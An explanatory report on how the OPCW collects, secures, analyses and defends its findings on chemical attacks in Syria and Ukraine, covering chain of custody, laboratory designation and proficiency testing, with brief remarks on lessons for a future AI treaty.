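# How the OPCW secures and defends its technical findings on chemical attacks, and what an AI treaty could learn from it

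## What does the OPCW find, and who decides what it means?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the international body that checks whether states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It is based in The Hague and began work in 1997, when the Convention entered into force. It has 193 member states. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2026), which reproduces a background paper by the OPCW, lists the four states that are not members: Israel, which signed but never ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which did neither. For much of its history, the organisation's main job was to watch states destroy their declared stocks, which totalled about 72,000 tonnes. The last of these were destroyed in July 2023 at a plant in Kentucky.

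Since 2014 the OPCW has also investigated chemical attacks during the war in Syria, where the government under suspicion was an OPCW member. Russia and the former Syrian government rejected many of its findings. The longest dispute is over Douma, a town outside Damascus where a deadly gas attack was reported on 7 April 2018. Two of the OPCW's own inspectors also disputed its findings on Douma.

People who design proposals for an international agreement on AI study the OPCW's record because their agreement would also need rival states to accept technical findings that harm them, made by people they do not control. The OPCW has been trying to produce such findings for more than a decade, despite open opposition from a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

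### What counts as a chemical weapon

Each member of the Convention promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, which rules out using them even in retaliation. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends mostly on what it is intended for. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Every such chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. Munitions designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment designed for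 use with those munitions, are also chemical weapons.

Lawyers call the rule about purpose the general purpose criterion, and chlorine is the standard example. Industry makes it in bulk, waterworks disinfect with it, and it is not on the Convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is legal, but the same cylinder is a chemical weapon if someone drops it on a house to poison the people inside.

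This makes chlorine cases harder to prove than cases involving sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use. Traces of chlorine have many innocent explanations, so investigators need evidence of how the gas got there and what somebody meant it to do. The definition also applies no matter who the user is. In the first report of the team that names perpetrators, the OPCW (2020) pointed out that even a "false flag" attack would count as use of chemical weapons if the people who staged it used real ones.

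### Who does what

The Technical Secretariat is the OPCW's staff, including its inspectors, under a Director-General. It visits sites, collects samples, interviews witnesses and reports what it finds. Two political bodies made up of governments sit above it: the Executive Council, with 41 members, and the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a seat. No state has a veto in either body. Both seek consensus but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so measures against Syria could pass over Russia's objections.

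If the Council has doubts about a state's compliance, its mildest step is to ask the state to fix the problem. If the state does not, the Conference can restrict or suspend the state's rights. Where the damage to the Convention is serious, the Conference can also recommend collective measures such as economic sanctions. The gravest cases can go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

Syria went through the first stages of this. In July 2020, after the Secretariat had attributed three attacks in March 2017 to Syrian forces, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used, declare any chemical weapons it still held, and clear up the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, according to the Director-General's monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026). In April 2021 the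 Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to take away Syria's rights to vote in either body, stand for the Council and hold office, SpaceWar reported. No member state had received this penalty before.

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate, and on 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. DW reported that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances". Under the 2021 terms, Syria was to recover its rights only when the Director-General could report all three measures complete, and in April 2026 the Director-General still reported that Syria had completed none of them. But in November 2025 the Conference had allowed the Council to take "any progress made" into account. Governments had changed their minds about what should follow from the findings on the attacks, although the findings themselves had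 not changed.

Four kinds of mission produce the findings in this story:

- The Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), which the Director-General set up on 29 April 2014, establishes whether anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. Its mandate stops short of who did it.
- The Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) was a shared body of the UN and the OPCW. The Security Council created it in August 2015 to name perpetrators, and it worked until its mandate ran out in late 2017.
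- The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) has done the naming since June 2019, on the strength of a Conference decision of June 2018. It takes cases in which the FFM found use or likely use and the JIM reached no conclusion.
- Technical assistance visits have no special connection with Syria. A state asks the OPCW to collect or receive samples and have them analysed, as the United Kingdom did in March 2018 after the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury.

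By April 2026 the Secretariat was running both fact-finding and attribution in Syria through a single Office of Special Missions, though the two tasks are still based on separate decisions.

The FFM does not find chemical weapons wherever it looks. By the count that the OPCW gives on its page about the mission, which is no newer than April 2024, the FFM had reported on 74 alleged uses and found use or likely use in 20: chlorine in 14, sarin in three and mustard agent in three. (The IIT, which evidently divides events up differently, began in 2019 from a list of 39 incidents. The JIM had already attributed six of them.)

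### Douma in outline

Syrian government forces and their allies besieged eastern Ghouta, the area of suburbs and farmland that includes Douma, from April 2013. In February 2018 they launched a full assault with Russian support, and by late March Douma was the last part still in opposition hands. According to the IIT's report on the attack (OPCW, 2023), talks on a surrender collapsed on 6 April and heavy air strikes resumed. On the evening of 7 April, reports spread of a chemical attack on two residential buildings. A yellow gas cylinder lay on a roof terrace at one, which investigators call Location 2, and another lay in a bedroom at the other, Location 4. The next morning Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that held the town, agreed to surrender. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed two Syrian military sites in response to the attack. The FFM was only able to collect its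 samples at the two buildings a week later, between 21 and 25 April. It published an interim report in July 2018, and its final report, published on 1 March 2019, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. On 27 January 2023 the IIT attributed the attack to the Syrian air force and reported that it had killed 43 named people.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

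Much of the argument about Douma mixes different kinds of claims. Each kind needs its own evidence, and the OPCW's rules assign each to a different body.

1. *A chemical was present.* Designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that the OPCW has tested and approved, establish this for each sample, and the Secretariat reports it. For Douma, the FFM reported a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine.
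2. *Someone used it as a weapon.* In Syria this is for the FFM to determine. It needs more than chemistry, so the mission also draws on witnesses, medical records and the remains of munitions. This was the finding of March 2019.
3. *A named party used it.* The JIM could make this statement and now the IIT can. For Douma, the IIT named the Syrian Arab Air Force and the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit that controlled the helicopter.
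4. *A state breached the Convention.* Only the political bodies, the Council and the Conference, can determine this within the OPCW. The UN can also take the matter up.

National or international courts decide criminal guilt, which is not on the list. The Secretariat passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares case files for those courts.

One of the first two statements can most easily be true while the other is false when the substance is something like chlorine. One version of the claim that the scenes at Douma were staged is that somebody splashed household bleach around. If so, a laboratory could be right about the chemistry while the FFM was wrong about the weapon.

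The line between the second statement and the third is clear on paper but less clear in practice. The FFM named nobody in 2019, but it had to ask how the cylinders arrived to judge whether they were weapons, and the answer makes some suspects more likely than others. Sanders-Zakre noted in *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* that independent analysts thought several details in the FFM's report were consistent with delivery by aircraft, and that no armed group in Syria had aircraft. The FFM had therefore published evidence that mattered a great deal to attribution, though it had no mandate to attribute, so it is unsurprising that its engineering work was criticised as much as its chemistry.

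The IIT can name a government as the perpetrator of a chemical attack, but it has repeated in its reports that it has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance, and that its task is to supply facts to the bodies that do. Commentators often treat a breach as following automatically when the perpetrator is a government. A post on the specialist blog Arms Control Law, *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), described the first IIT report as the first time the Secretariat had formally charged a member state. The word "accused" is about right, because the final finding is left to other bodies. A perpetrator can also be identified without establishing a treaty breach. In 2024 the IIT attributed a mustard attack at Marea to the Islamic State group, which is not a party to any treaty. And a state can breach the Convention without using chemical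 weapons itself, for example by failing to investigate or punish their use on its territory.

### How sure is "reasonable grounds"?

Both the FFM and the IIT reach their conclusions on "reasonable grounds". Under the definition in the first IIT report, investigators need enough reliable information, consistent with whatever else they know, to give a person of ordinary caution good reason to think that a particular person or organisation took part. The IIT took the standard from other international inquiries, including those on Darfur, Myanmar and North Korea.

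The nearest equivalent in criminal law is the standard for an arrest warrant. Judges of the International Criminal Court need reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime before they issue a warrant. To convict, they need to meet the much higher standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. An IIT finding therefore means roughly the same as a warrant, that there is a serious case, based on real evidence, for the party to answer.

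Russia has used this against the reports. In June 2020 its ambassador to the United Nations, Vassily Nebenzia (2020), in *Lettre datée du 19 juin 2020, adressée au Secrétaire général*, circulated a memorandum arguing that the words "reasonable grounds to believe" showed that the IIT had been unable to reach an unequivocal conclusion. The phrase does leave room for doubt, and anyone who presents an IIT report as a conviction is overstating it, but it does not show that the IIT was unable to reach a firmer conclusion. The Secretariat announced the standard in June 2019, as the team was starting work, and the IIT has used it in every report since. A case that barely met the standard would be reported in the same words as one that far exceeded it. The OPCW (2026) used them again in the fifth IIT report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in 2016, although this time the new Syrian authorities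 had given the investigators full access to the country and handed over documents.

The same point also counts against the OPCW's defenders, because a formula that does not vary with the evidence does not show how far above the threshold a finding sits. The IIT attaches no probabilities to its conclusions either. The FFM's wording on Douma was more informative in one respect, because it was graded. The FFM found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon, said the chemical was "likely" molecular chlorine (chlorine gas), and called it only "possible" that the two yellow cylinders were the source. Summaries of the 2019 report tend to merge these into the claim that the OPCW found chlorine cylinders had been dropped on Douma. The FFM did not conclude that, though the IIT did four years later.

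A harder objection is that the standard is too low for the use governments make of it. A prosecutor who receives the IIT's file still has to prove the case in court, but the Council and the Conference vote without holding a trial. A state can therefore lose its rights in the organisation over a finding that meets roughly the standard of proof for an arrest warrant, without any judge having tested the evidence. But nobody goes to prison as a result, and the penalty can be reversed, as Syria's was. The Convention also requires the Secretariat to tell the Council even about "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" over a state's compliance, which is a lower bar than reasonable grounds. If the Secretariat had to wait for criminal proof, a government could block a finding by keeping investigators out. Syria under Assad did keep the IIT out, and the team could not force anyone to let it in.

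## How is a sample protected between the site and the laboratory?

A laboratory can identify what is in a sample, but a government that rejects the result can always claim that the sample came from somewhere else. The OPCW answers this objection with a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the sample, when, and under what seals.

The rules come from three sources. The Convention's Verification Annex covers samples from any inspection in Part II and investigations of alleged use in Part XI. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis During Investigations of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* (1997), a decision of the Conference, adds practical instructions. The Secretariat's internal procedures, summarised in Annex 2 of the IIT's report on Douma, supply the detail. Strictly, Part XI applies only when a state formally requests an investigation of alleged use, and the missions in Syria and Ukraine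 had other legal bases. The IIT still used the alleged-use rules as guidance and adapted them to its situation.

### From the site to The Hague

Under Part XI, inspectors may take any kind and quantity of sample they consider necessary, including munition fragments, soil, water and blood. The 1997 decision assumed that a team would rarely arrive sooner than three to five days after an attack. By then much of a volatile chemical has evaporated or broken down, so inspectors favour materials that soak chemicals up, such as concrete, and laboratories look for breakdown products and stable by-products as well as the original agent. Samples from people require informed consent, and only the team's own medical staff may take them.

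The team also collects blanks, which are samples of the same material from nearby spots that the chemical did not reach. Blanks are needed to tell whether a chlorine compound in the concrete came from an attack or was common in the neighbourhood. At Douma, the inspectors took a blank of concrete debris 20 metres from the entrance to the building at Location 2.

Each item gets a code, a written description and a numbered tamper-proof seal, and the team photographs or films the work. Anyone swapping the concrete for another piece would have to break the seal, and a replacement seal would have the wrong number.

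Seals do less to prevent accidental contamination, which can happen during packing, on a drive through an area where vapour lingers, through contact with dirty protective clothing, or when somebody opens the package in a laboratory. Clean handling and layers of packaging protect against this. The team also keeps samples cold and dark, if necessary under nitrogen, to slow their decay. The drafters assumed that samples would usually travel on a commercial airline, so inspectors have to bring packaging that meets the airline's rules.

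The sample goes first to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff check its code, description and seal number against the record. They then divide the concrete into portions, or extract the chemicals with a solvent and divide the extract, and put the portions into fresh containers. They include negative controls, which are clean, and positive controls, to which they have added a known chemical, in the shipment. They analyse both kinds of control in detail before sending the shipment, so they know what an outside laboratory should find in them.

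Under the 1997 decision, the labels must not reveal which containers hold the real sample and which hold controls. A laboratory that reports a chemical weapon in a clean control has contaminated its equipment or made the result up. If it finds nothing in a spiked control, its methods are not good enough. Concealing which is which also makes it harder for a government to pressure its national laboratory, because the chemists do not know which result would help or hurt. This works only if the controls resemble the real samples, so the decision asks for blanks that match them as closely as possible.

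The Verification Annex requires analysis by at least two designated laboratories, and the 1997 decision allows up to three to work at the same time. Each laboratory checks the seals against the custody form when the sample arrives and follows written instructions on which chemicals to look for. The laboratories report only to the Director-General, and if their results disagree, further analysis should follow. The OPCW does not publicly disclose which laboratories work on which case, according to its web page *Designated Laboratories*.

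Finally, the laboratories return any unused material to the Secretariat. If there is enough material, the OPCW keeps a reference sample until the investigation is over and the member states have studied the results. The host state may also keep a portion of each sample or take a duplicate. This guards against later denial, since a government that disputes the result can test its own sample.

Storage can't fully protect a sample, because some chemicals keep breaking down in the container. Timperley, Forman and other members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board advised it on how to store samples for long periods. Old samples can still be useful. The FFM brought a piece of copper electrical wire back from Douma in May 2018 but never had it analysed. The IIT, which started work on Douma in January 2021, found that the wire had stayed in pristine condition at the OPCW Laboratory and sent it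 to a forensic institute.

### What custody cannot show

A custody record begins when somebody picks up the sample, so it doesn't cover what happened at the site before that. Inspectors could perfectly document a piece of concrete that somebody had splashed with bleach a week earlier. Seals don't help if the collector is dishonest, because a person who plants a false sample can seal and label it correctly.

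The second problem matters most when inspectors cannot reach the site and have to accept samples from people involved in the conflict. The 1997 decision was written for a team that does its own sampling, and it contains no rule on samples taken by anyone else. The IIT has filled the gap by looking for documents, photographs, video, forensic analysis or witness testimony to support any sample that others took, and by asking specialists to check where and when the images were made. It says that its conclusions rest on the "combination, consistency, and corroboration" of all the information and not on single items. This is a reasonable way to handle imperfect evidence, but it replaces a yes-or-no test of whether the chain of custody is unbroken with a judgement, which governments can dispute much more easily.

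### Douma: the inspectors took the samples

The FFM collected 44 samples at Location 2 on 21 April 2018 and 20 at Location 4 on 25 April. They included surface wipes, concrete, wood, fabric, plastic and paint flakes. A witness handed over five more. The Secretariat kept and documented custody of the samples from the moment they were collected or received, and sent a selection to two designated laboratories.

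Custody records cannot rule out tampering in the two weeks between the attack and the inspectors' arrival. By then, control of the town had passed from Jaysh al-Islam to the government's side. Russian officers visited Location 2 on 9 April, Russian military police began patrolling the town on about 12 April, and they were in charge of security at both buildings when the inspectors arrived. If opponents of the Syrian government planted the traces, they would have had to do it in the first few days, before Russia, Syria's ally, began patrolling the town.

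The OPCW never took custody of the two gas cylinders, the most important objects, in the way it did with the samples. In May 2018, the Syrian authorities notified the organisation that they had moved the cylinders to a secure location for their own investigation.

By contrast, no OPCW inspector was responsible for one sample from Douma during the 107 days between its collection and its arrival at a designated laboratory. A person the IIT identifies only as "a third party" took the sample, a piece of concrete, from the room under the crater at Location 2 on 8 April 2018, the day after the attack. The IIT reports that it was able to reconstruct the chain of custody from that day until 24 July 2018, when the laboratory first received and analysed the sample.

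The IIT reconstructed the chain of custody from whatever records and testimony survived, whereas the Secretariat recorded each handover of its own samples as it happened. If the reconstruction is right, the laboratory received the same concrete that was taken from the building, but this still depends on the honesty of the people who held it. The first recipient that the IIT mentions is a designated laboratory, so the sample apparently did not go first to the OPCW Laboratory, where it would usually have been split and sent on with disguised controls.

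This piece of concrete had the weakest custody but gave the strongest result for chlorine gas. A third designated laboratory, which the IIT relied on in addition to the two that the FFM had used, found tetrachlorophenol in it. The IIT treats this compound as a clear sign of chlorine gas, because bleach is not known to produce it. The FFM's own concrete from the edge of the crater contained only a less chlorinated relative, which bleach can produce. The sample's great advantage was that somebody took it within a day or so of the attack, two weeks before the inspectors arrived. The case for chlorine does not depend on it alone, since the IIT also drew on wood that the inspectors took from the basement themselves, but a reader who distrusts the third party should give the concrete less weight than the IIT did.

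### Khan Shaykhun: most of the samples came from others

On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria that opposition groups then held. The FFM never visited the town because it considered the journey too dangerous. Other people had collected the soil and other environmental samples it received, and it acknowledged in its June 2017 report that it could not verify the samples' chain of custody back to the site.

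Russia objected that the FFM had ignored the OPCW's own principles. Russia argued that a sample counts as evidence only if inspectors collect it themselves and keep it in their custody from then on. Many of the FFM's samples had passed through organisations working in opposition territory, such as the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service that Russia accuses of staging attacks.

Russia was right about the custody gap, but the FFM also had evidence that the gap did not affect. Ambulances had taken some of the victims to Turkey, where members of the mission attended three autopsies. Designated laboratories found signs of sarin or a similar substance in samples from those bodies and from hospital patients. Nobody could easily have swapped a sample that an inspector had watched a doctor take. The autopsies could not show where the victims had breathed in the gas, so the FFM still needed witnesses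 and samples from the town.

The Syrian government helped narrow this gap by giving the FFM its own samples, which it said came from the site and which also contained sarin. None of these samples had a good chain of custody, but dismissing them all would mean supposing that both rescue workers in opposition territory and the government had obtained sarin-contaminated material some other way. The FFM concluded that people had been exposed to sarin or a sarin-like substance. The JIM later addressed the separate question of who had released it.

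### Ukraine: the state collects and the OPCW checks

Ukraine's own investigators collect samples near the front, and the government then asks the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. The chemical at issue is CS, a tear gas that the Convention allows for riot control but bans as a method of warfare.

By the summer of 2025 the Secretariat had issued three reports on such visits. In November 2024, the OPCW (2024) reported CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench, and the visiting team concluded that Ukraine had maintained the chain of custody for three samples. In February 2025, the OPCW (2025) reported CS in grenades, soil and vegetation from positions along the front, and the visiting team reached the same conclusion for nine samples.

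The third, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), published on 20 June 2025, gives the fullest account of how a sample is protected. It concerns an observation post near the village of Mariivka, across the Dnieper from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Late in the morning of 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards intercepted the video feed of an approaching drone and shot at it when it was about 30 metres from their position. The drone came down and caught fire. Soldiers who went to put out the fire reported finding two grenades beside the drone. One soldier took photographs and short videos shortly after noon. The next day, several cameras recorded investigators from the Ukrainian security service as they collected samples.

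The visiting team had not seen any of this, so it checked whether the evidence was consistent. Ukraine supplied a custody form for each of the seven samples, and lists of hash values for its video files. (A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.) The team examined the metadata of the images, filmed the messages about the incident on witnesses' phones, and interviewed six people with no Ukrainian officials in the room apart from the witness. It inspected the original packaging and seals, then put each sample inside a second sealed package. Ukrainian observers watched staff open the packages at the OPCW Laboratory, which makes it harder for Ukraine to claim later that samples were swapped there. The samples then went to two designated laboratories by the normal route.

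The team found that Ukraine's procedures were "overall" in line with international standards and that it could corroborate Ukraine's account of the custody. Ukraine later made a stronger claim to the Executive Council, that the evidence had been collected and handed over in full compliance with the rules. The team had noticed, for instance, that nobody had collected what looked like part of a fuse, visible in a photograph near one grenade.

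One laboratory also found a very low level of CS in a control sample, soil that the Ukrainian investigators had taken about 15 metres from one of the grenades as a clean comparison. The gas may have drifted that far, remained from an earlier incident (the February report had covered the same post), or been transferred while somebody handled the samples. By the standard of the 1997 decision, this soil was not a proper blank, and it cannot help show that the ground was clean beforehand. This weakens the evidence only slightly, because a plant sample from a similar distance was clean in both laboratories, and both found CS inside the better-preserved grenade, where drifting gas is an unlikely explanation.

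The other laboratory found no CS in that soil, and the two also differed on the burnt grenade, the soil beside it and the drone. The same laboratory detected CS in all four cases, which looks more like a difference in sensitivity at trace levels than a contradiction.

None of this establishes who sent the drone. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* says of the February report that the OPCW did not identify who was responsible. Ukraine has therefore made the attribution itself. In November 2026, the Secretariat published, at Ukraine's request, a national investigation that blames Russian troops for using CS near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian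 troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the investigation as Ukraine's own work, done with help from the OPCW. The OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, which is a narrower assurance than the accusation itself (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026).

Russia rejects both the visits and the investigation. In September 2026 its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, questioned the honesty and impartiality of the experts who had gone to Ukraine and called their report full of inconsistencies and manipulation. *В России усомнились в честности экспертов ОЗХО, бравших пробы на Украине* (Balakirev, 2026), an article for a Russian state outlet, quotes these charges but names no specific seal, form or result that was wrong. According to Vivdych, Tarabrin made a more specific charge about the November investigation, saying that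 its 79 pages rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. If he is right, Ukraine's case about who used the gas would be weaker, but it would not change what the laboratories found in the grenades.

Sputnik's *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, reports that Russia has also asked for a visit, so that OPCW experts can investigate alleged Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals. The request cites Article VIII, 38(e) of the Convention, the same paragraph Ukraine used. The visit may take place in 2027, according to Fenin's *Следствие везли* (2026). If Russia hands over samples that its own investigators have collected, it will be asking other states to accept the kind of evidence it rejected over Khan Shaykhun, and the OPCW will have to check Russia's forms, seals and videos as it checked Ukraine's.

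## Who may analyse a sample, and how are the laboratories tested?

The OPCW has its own laboratory, but it leaves the analysis of samples from suspected attacks to the national laboratories it has designated. Most of these belong to defence ministries or armed forces, and some of their governments accuse each other of using chemical weapons. The OPCW therefore needs evidence of a laboratory's competence that does not depend on trusting its government. It gets this evidence from outside accreditation and regular tests.

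The laboratories also analyse samples from the field. The OPCW says its teams took 15 samples in November 2025 and January 2026 at three undeclared sites in Syria that may have belonged to the old chemical weapons programme. A sample from one of the sites had already tested positive in August 2025 for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. The teams took four more samples there in January so that designated laboratories could clarify the result.

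### How a laboratory qualifies

According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs a quality system that meets ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent. An internationally recognised accreditation body must accredit that system, and the accreditation must cover chemical warfare agents and related compounds.

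The laboratory must also have taken part in at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests, and must have scored three A's, or two A's and a B, in the last three it took. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024) points out in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* that a laboratory gets a B when it misses one chemical, so it can miss only one chemical across three consecutive tests. Recent tests have contained seven or eight chemicals each, so the rule allows one miss in more than 20. Bekiroğlu Ataş runs Türkiye's designated laboratory, which began taking the tests in 2017 and gained designation in 2024.

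To keep its designation, a laboratory normally has to take a test, or help to run one, every calendar year. If it does badly, the Director-General can suspend or withdraw its designation. In either case, it receives no more authentic samples (real samples from inspections and investigations) until it meets the conditions again.

### How a test works

The Secretariat runs two tests a year for environmental samples such as soil and water. For each test, one designated laboratory prepares the samples and another reviews the results. For the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one reviewed the results.

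Each participant receives six containers, in two sets of three. According to Bekiroğlu Ataş, a set might consist of soil with the test chemicals in it, clean soil of the same kind, and a control that contains other known chemicals. The laboratory has 15 days to identify the chemicals and report them. In Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, describes working weekends and long hours.

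The participants do not know which chemicals to expect, and one or two are often missing from the reference databases, so they have to work out those structures themselves. They usually separate the mixture and pass it through a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and weighs them. Because different molecules can give similar fragments, a laboratory is expected to support each identification with more than one technique.

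Most of the seven chemicals in the 58th test were traces that weapons leave behind rather than the weapons themselves. Thiodiglycol, for example, forms when sulfur mustard reacts with water, and pinacolyl methylphosphonate remains after the nerve agent soman breaks down. This makes the test realistic, since inspectors often arrive after the original agent has gone.

The OPCW (2026) published the grades of all 25 regular participants by name. Five other laboratories took part on a trial basis, without a grade.

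| Grade | What the laboratory did | Regular participants, 58th test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Identified every chemical, with sufficient data | 12 |
| B | Identified all but one | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 3 |
| D | Identified fewer than half | 2 |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there, or reported late or not at all | 0 |

A laboratory gets credit for identifying a chemical only if its data prove the identification. Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because the evaluators found its data insufficient for all of them. Seven of the eight laboratories with a B had also reported all seven, but each had insufficient data for one. The evaluators are strict about this because another chemist, possibly one working for a hostile government, should be able to reach the same answer from the data.

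The participants discussed the provisional grades with the Secretariat in February 2026 and then had two weeks to comment. Any laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and what it has done about it before the OPCW lets it take another test.

The twelve laboratories with an A included both of China's, both of Russia's, Iran's, Porton Down, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. It is awkward for Russia to dismiss the whole network as incompetent when the same system gave its own laboratories top marks. Rival states also mark each other's work. In the OPCW (2025) schedule for the following tests, a Chinese laboratory was to evaluate the 59th test and Lawrence Livermore the 60th. Porton Down was to prepare blood and urine samples for a test that another Chinese laboratory would evaluate. States could copy this arrangement to test AI evaluators jointly.

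A proficiency test measures a laboratory's skill but not its honesty. Laboratories know they are being tested and have every reason to do well, so a government that wanted its laboratory to falsify a result would wait for a real case. The disguised controls that the OPCW sends with authentic samples offer some protection against this.

### Blood and urine

Since 2016 the OPCW has designated laboratories separately for biomedical samples, which come from people. Biomedical samples can show that somebody was exposed to a chemical, which a soil sample can't. They are also harder to analyse, because the laboratory needs more sensitive instruments and experience with biological material. A laboratory can hold either designation or both.

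There is only one biomedical test a year, and designated laboratories normally have to take every one. On their last two tests, they must score two A's, or an A and a B. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024), a laboratory can be suspended for a single C or D, for two B's in a row, or for an F, unless it got the F by reporting a chemical that was not there. That case is evidently left for the harsher penalty, withdrawal of designation.

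The tenth biomedical test, in 2025, used two nerve agents of the Novichok type, A-230 and A-232, and the acids they break down into. The OPCW (2025) reported that 22 of the 24 regular participants found all four chemicals and received an A. A South Korean laboratory got a B. A Moroccan police laboratory missed all four and reported two chemicals that were not in the samples, so it got an F.

In August 2024, 18 biomedical laboratories in 14 states were designated, though one of the laboratories was suspended. An Indian defence laboratory had the only failing record on the list, having just scored a C. It got an A the next year, but this did not satisfy the rule because the C was still one of its last two grades.

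No official test exists yet for toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The OPCW (2026) ran a second trial test for ricin, which comes from castor beans, between August 2025 and March 2026. Taking part was voluntary and had no effect on a laboratory's designation.

### The list in March 2026

After the 58th test, the OPCW counted 29 designated environmental laboratories in 24 states. Four of the laboratories were suspended. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States each had two laboratories. Iran and Pakistan had one each, as did most of the European states on the list. In August 2024 the OPCW (2024) had counted 30 laboratories in 25 states. The results of the 59th test were due for discussion on 14 July 2026, so the list may have changed since March.

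Porton Down's last three grades were B, A and A, which is a pass. The Polish armed forces' laboratory had A, A and C, which is a fail because any C means a fail, whatever the other grades. The Japanese army's laboratory also failed, with C, C and B.

Under this rule, the Japanese laboratory could return sooner than the Polish one, even though the Polish laboratory has the better record. Two more A's would give the Japanese laboratory B, A and A, which is enough. The Polish laboratory needs three more good results before the C drops out of its last three. It identified all seven chemicals in the 58th test, but received no grade because it was only a trial participant.

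The OPCW did not name the four suspended laboratories, but only four on the list clearly fall short of the rule: the Polish and Japanese laboratories, a Romanian military laboratory and one of the two in India. The condition about three of the last five tests seems to apply only when a laboratory first seeks designation. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had grades for only two of the last five tests, but it had three A's in a row and was apparently in good standing.

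### Why one laboratory is not enough

The Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse each sample, so that no finding depends on a single team, set of instruments or country. Even a laboratory that gets straight A's in its tests can make a mistake. Its equipment may carry traces from an earlier job, or a chemist may misread a faint signal. A government could also pressure its own scientists.

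The published designation rules contain no numerical measure of agreement between laboratories. The tests require laboratories to identify the chemicals present but not to measure their amounts, so two laboratories agree if both identify the same chemical with adequate data, even if they would estimate different amounts. Under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), the Secretariat also assesses each laboratory's work separately, checking whether it correctly identified the chemicals in the control samples and whether its report meets the standard of a proficiency test. If a laboratory got its controls wrong, its result on the real sample would be unreliable even if it matched the other laboratory's.

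Results are harder to interpret when one laboratory finds a chemical and the other does not. If the amount is tiny, the more sensitive laboratory may have detected what the other could not, as probably happened with some of the tear-gas samples from Mariivka. If the amount is large, one of the laboratories has probably made an error.

A second laboratory can greatly reduce the risk of a false finding. Suppose each laboratory wrongly reports a chemical in 1% of the cases where it is absent, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Both would then err in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of those cases, or one in 10,000. The chance that both wrongly report the same chemical is even lower.

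Now suppose that in 0.5% of cases the sample itself is faulty, for example because somebody contaminated it before it was divided. Both laboratories then correctly identify a chemical that should not be there. If *p* is each laboratory's own error rate and *s* is the chance of a shared fault, the chance that both give the wrong answer is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*². With *p* at 1% and *s* at 0.5%, this is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001, or about 0.51%, which is roughly one case in 196.

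| Laboratories that must all agree | Chance of a wrong result, no shared fault | With a 0.5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1.50% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

A second laboratory is well worth having because it cuts the risk by about two thirds, even when the laboratories may share a fault. A third laboratory reduces the risk by almost nothing more, but halving the chance of a shared fault would bring the risk with two laboratories down to 0.26%. More laboratories cannot make up for bad custody, so the concrete from Douma that a third party collected would be no safer as evidence if ten laboratories had analysed it.

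The 1% error rate is an assumption and may be too low. No laboratory got an F for a false positive in the 58th test, but one of the 24 regular participants did in the tenth biomedical test. That laboratory was not on the designated list, and a designated laboratory that made this mistake would be unlikely to stay on it. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the figure. If each laboratory erred 3% of the time, the risk with two laboratories would rise only from 0.51% to 0.59%.

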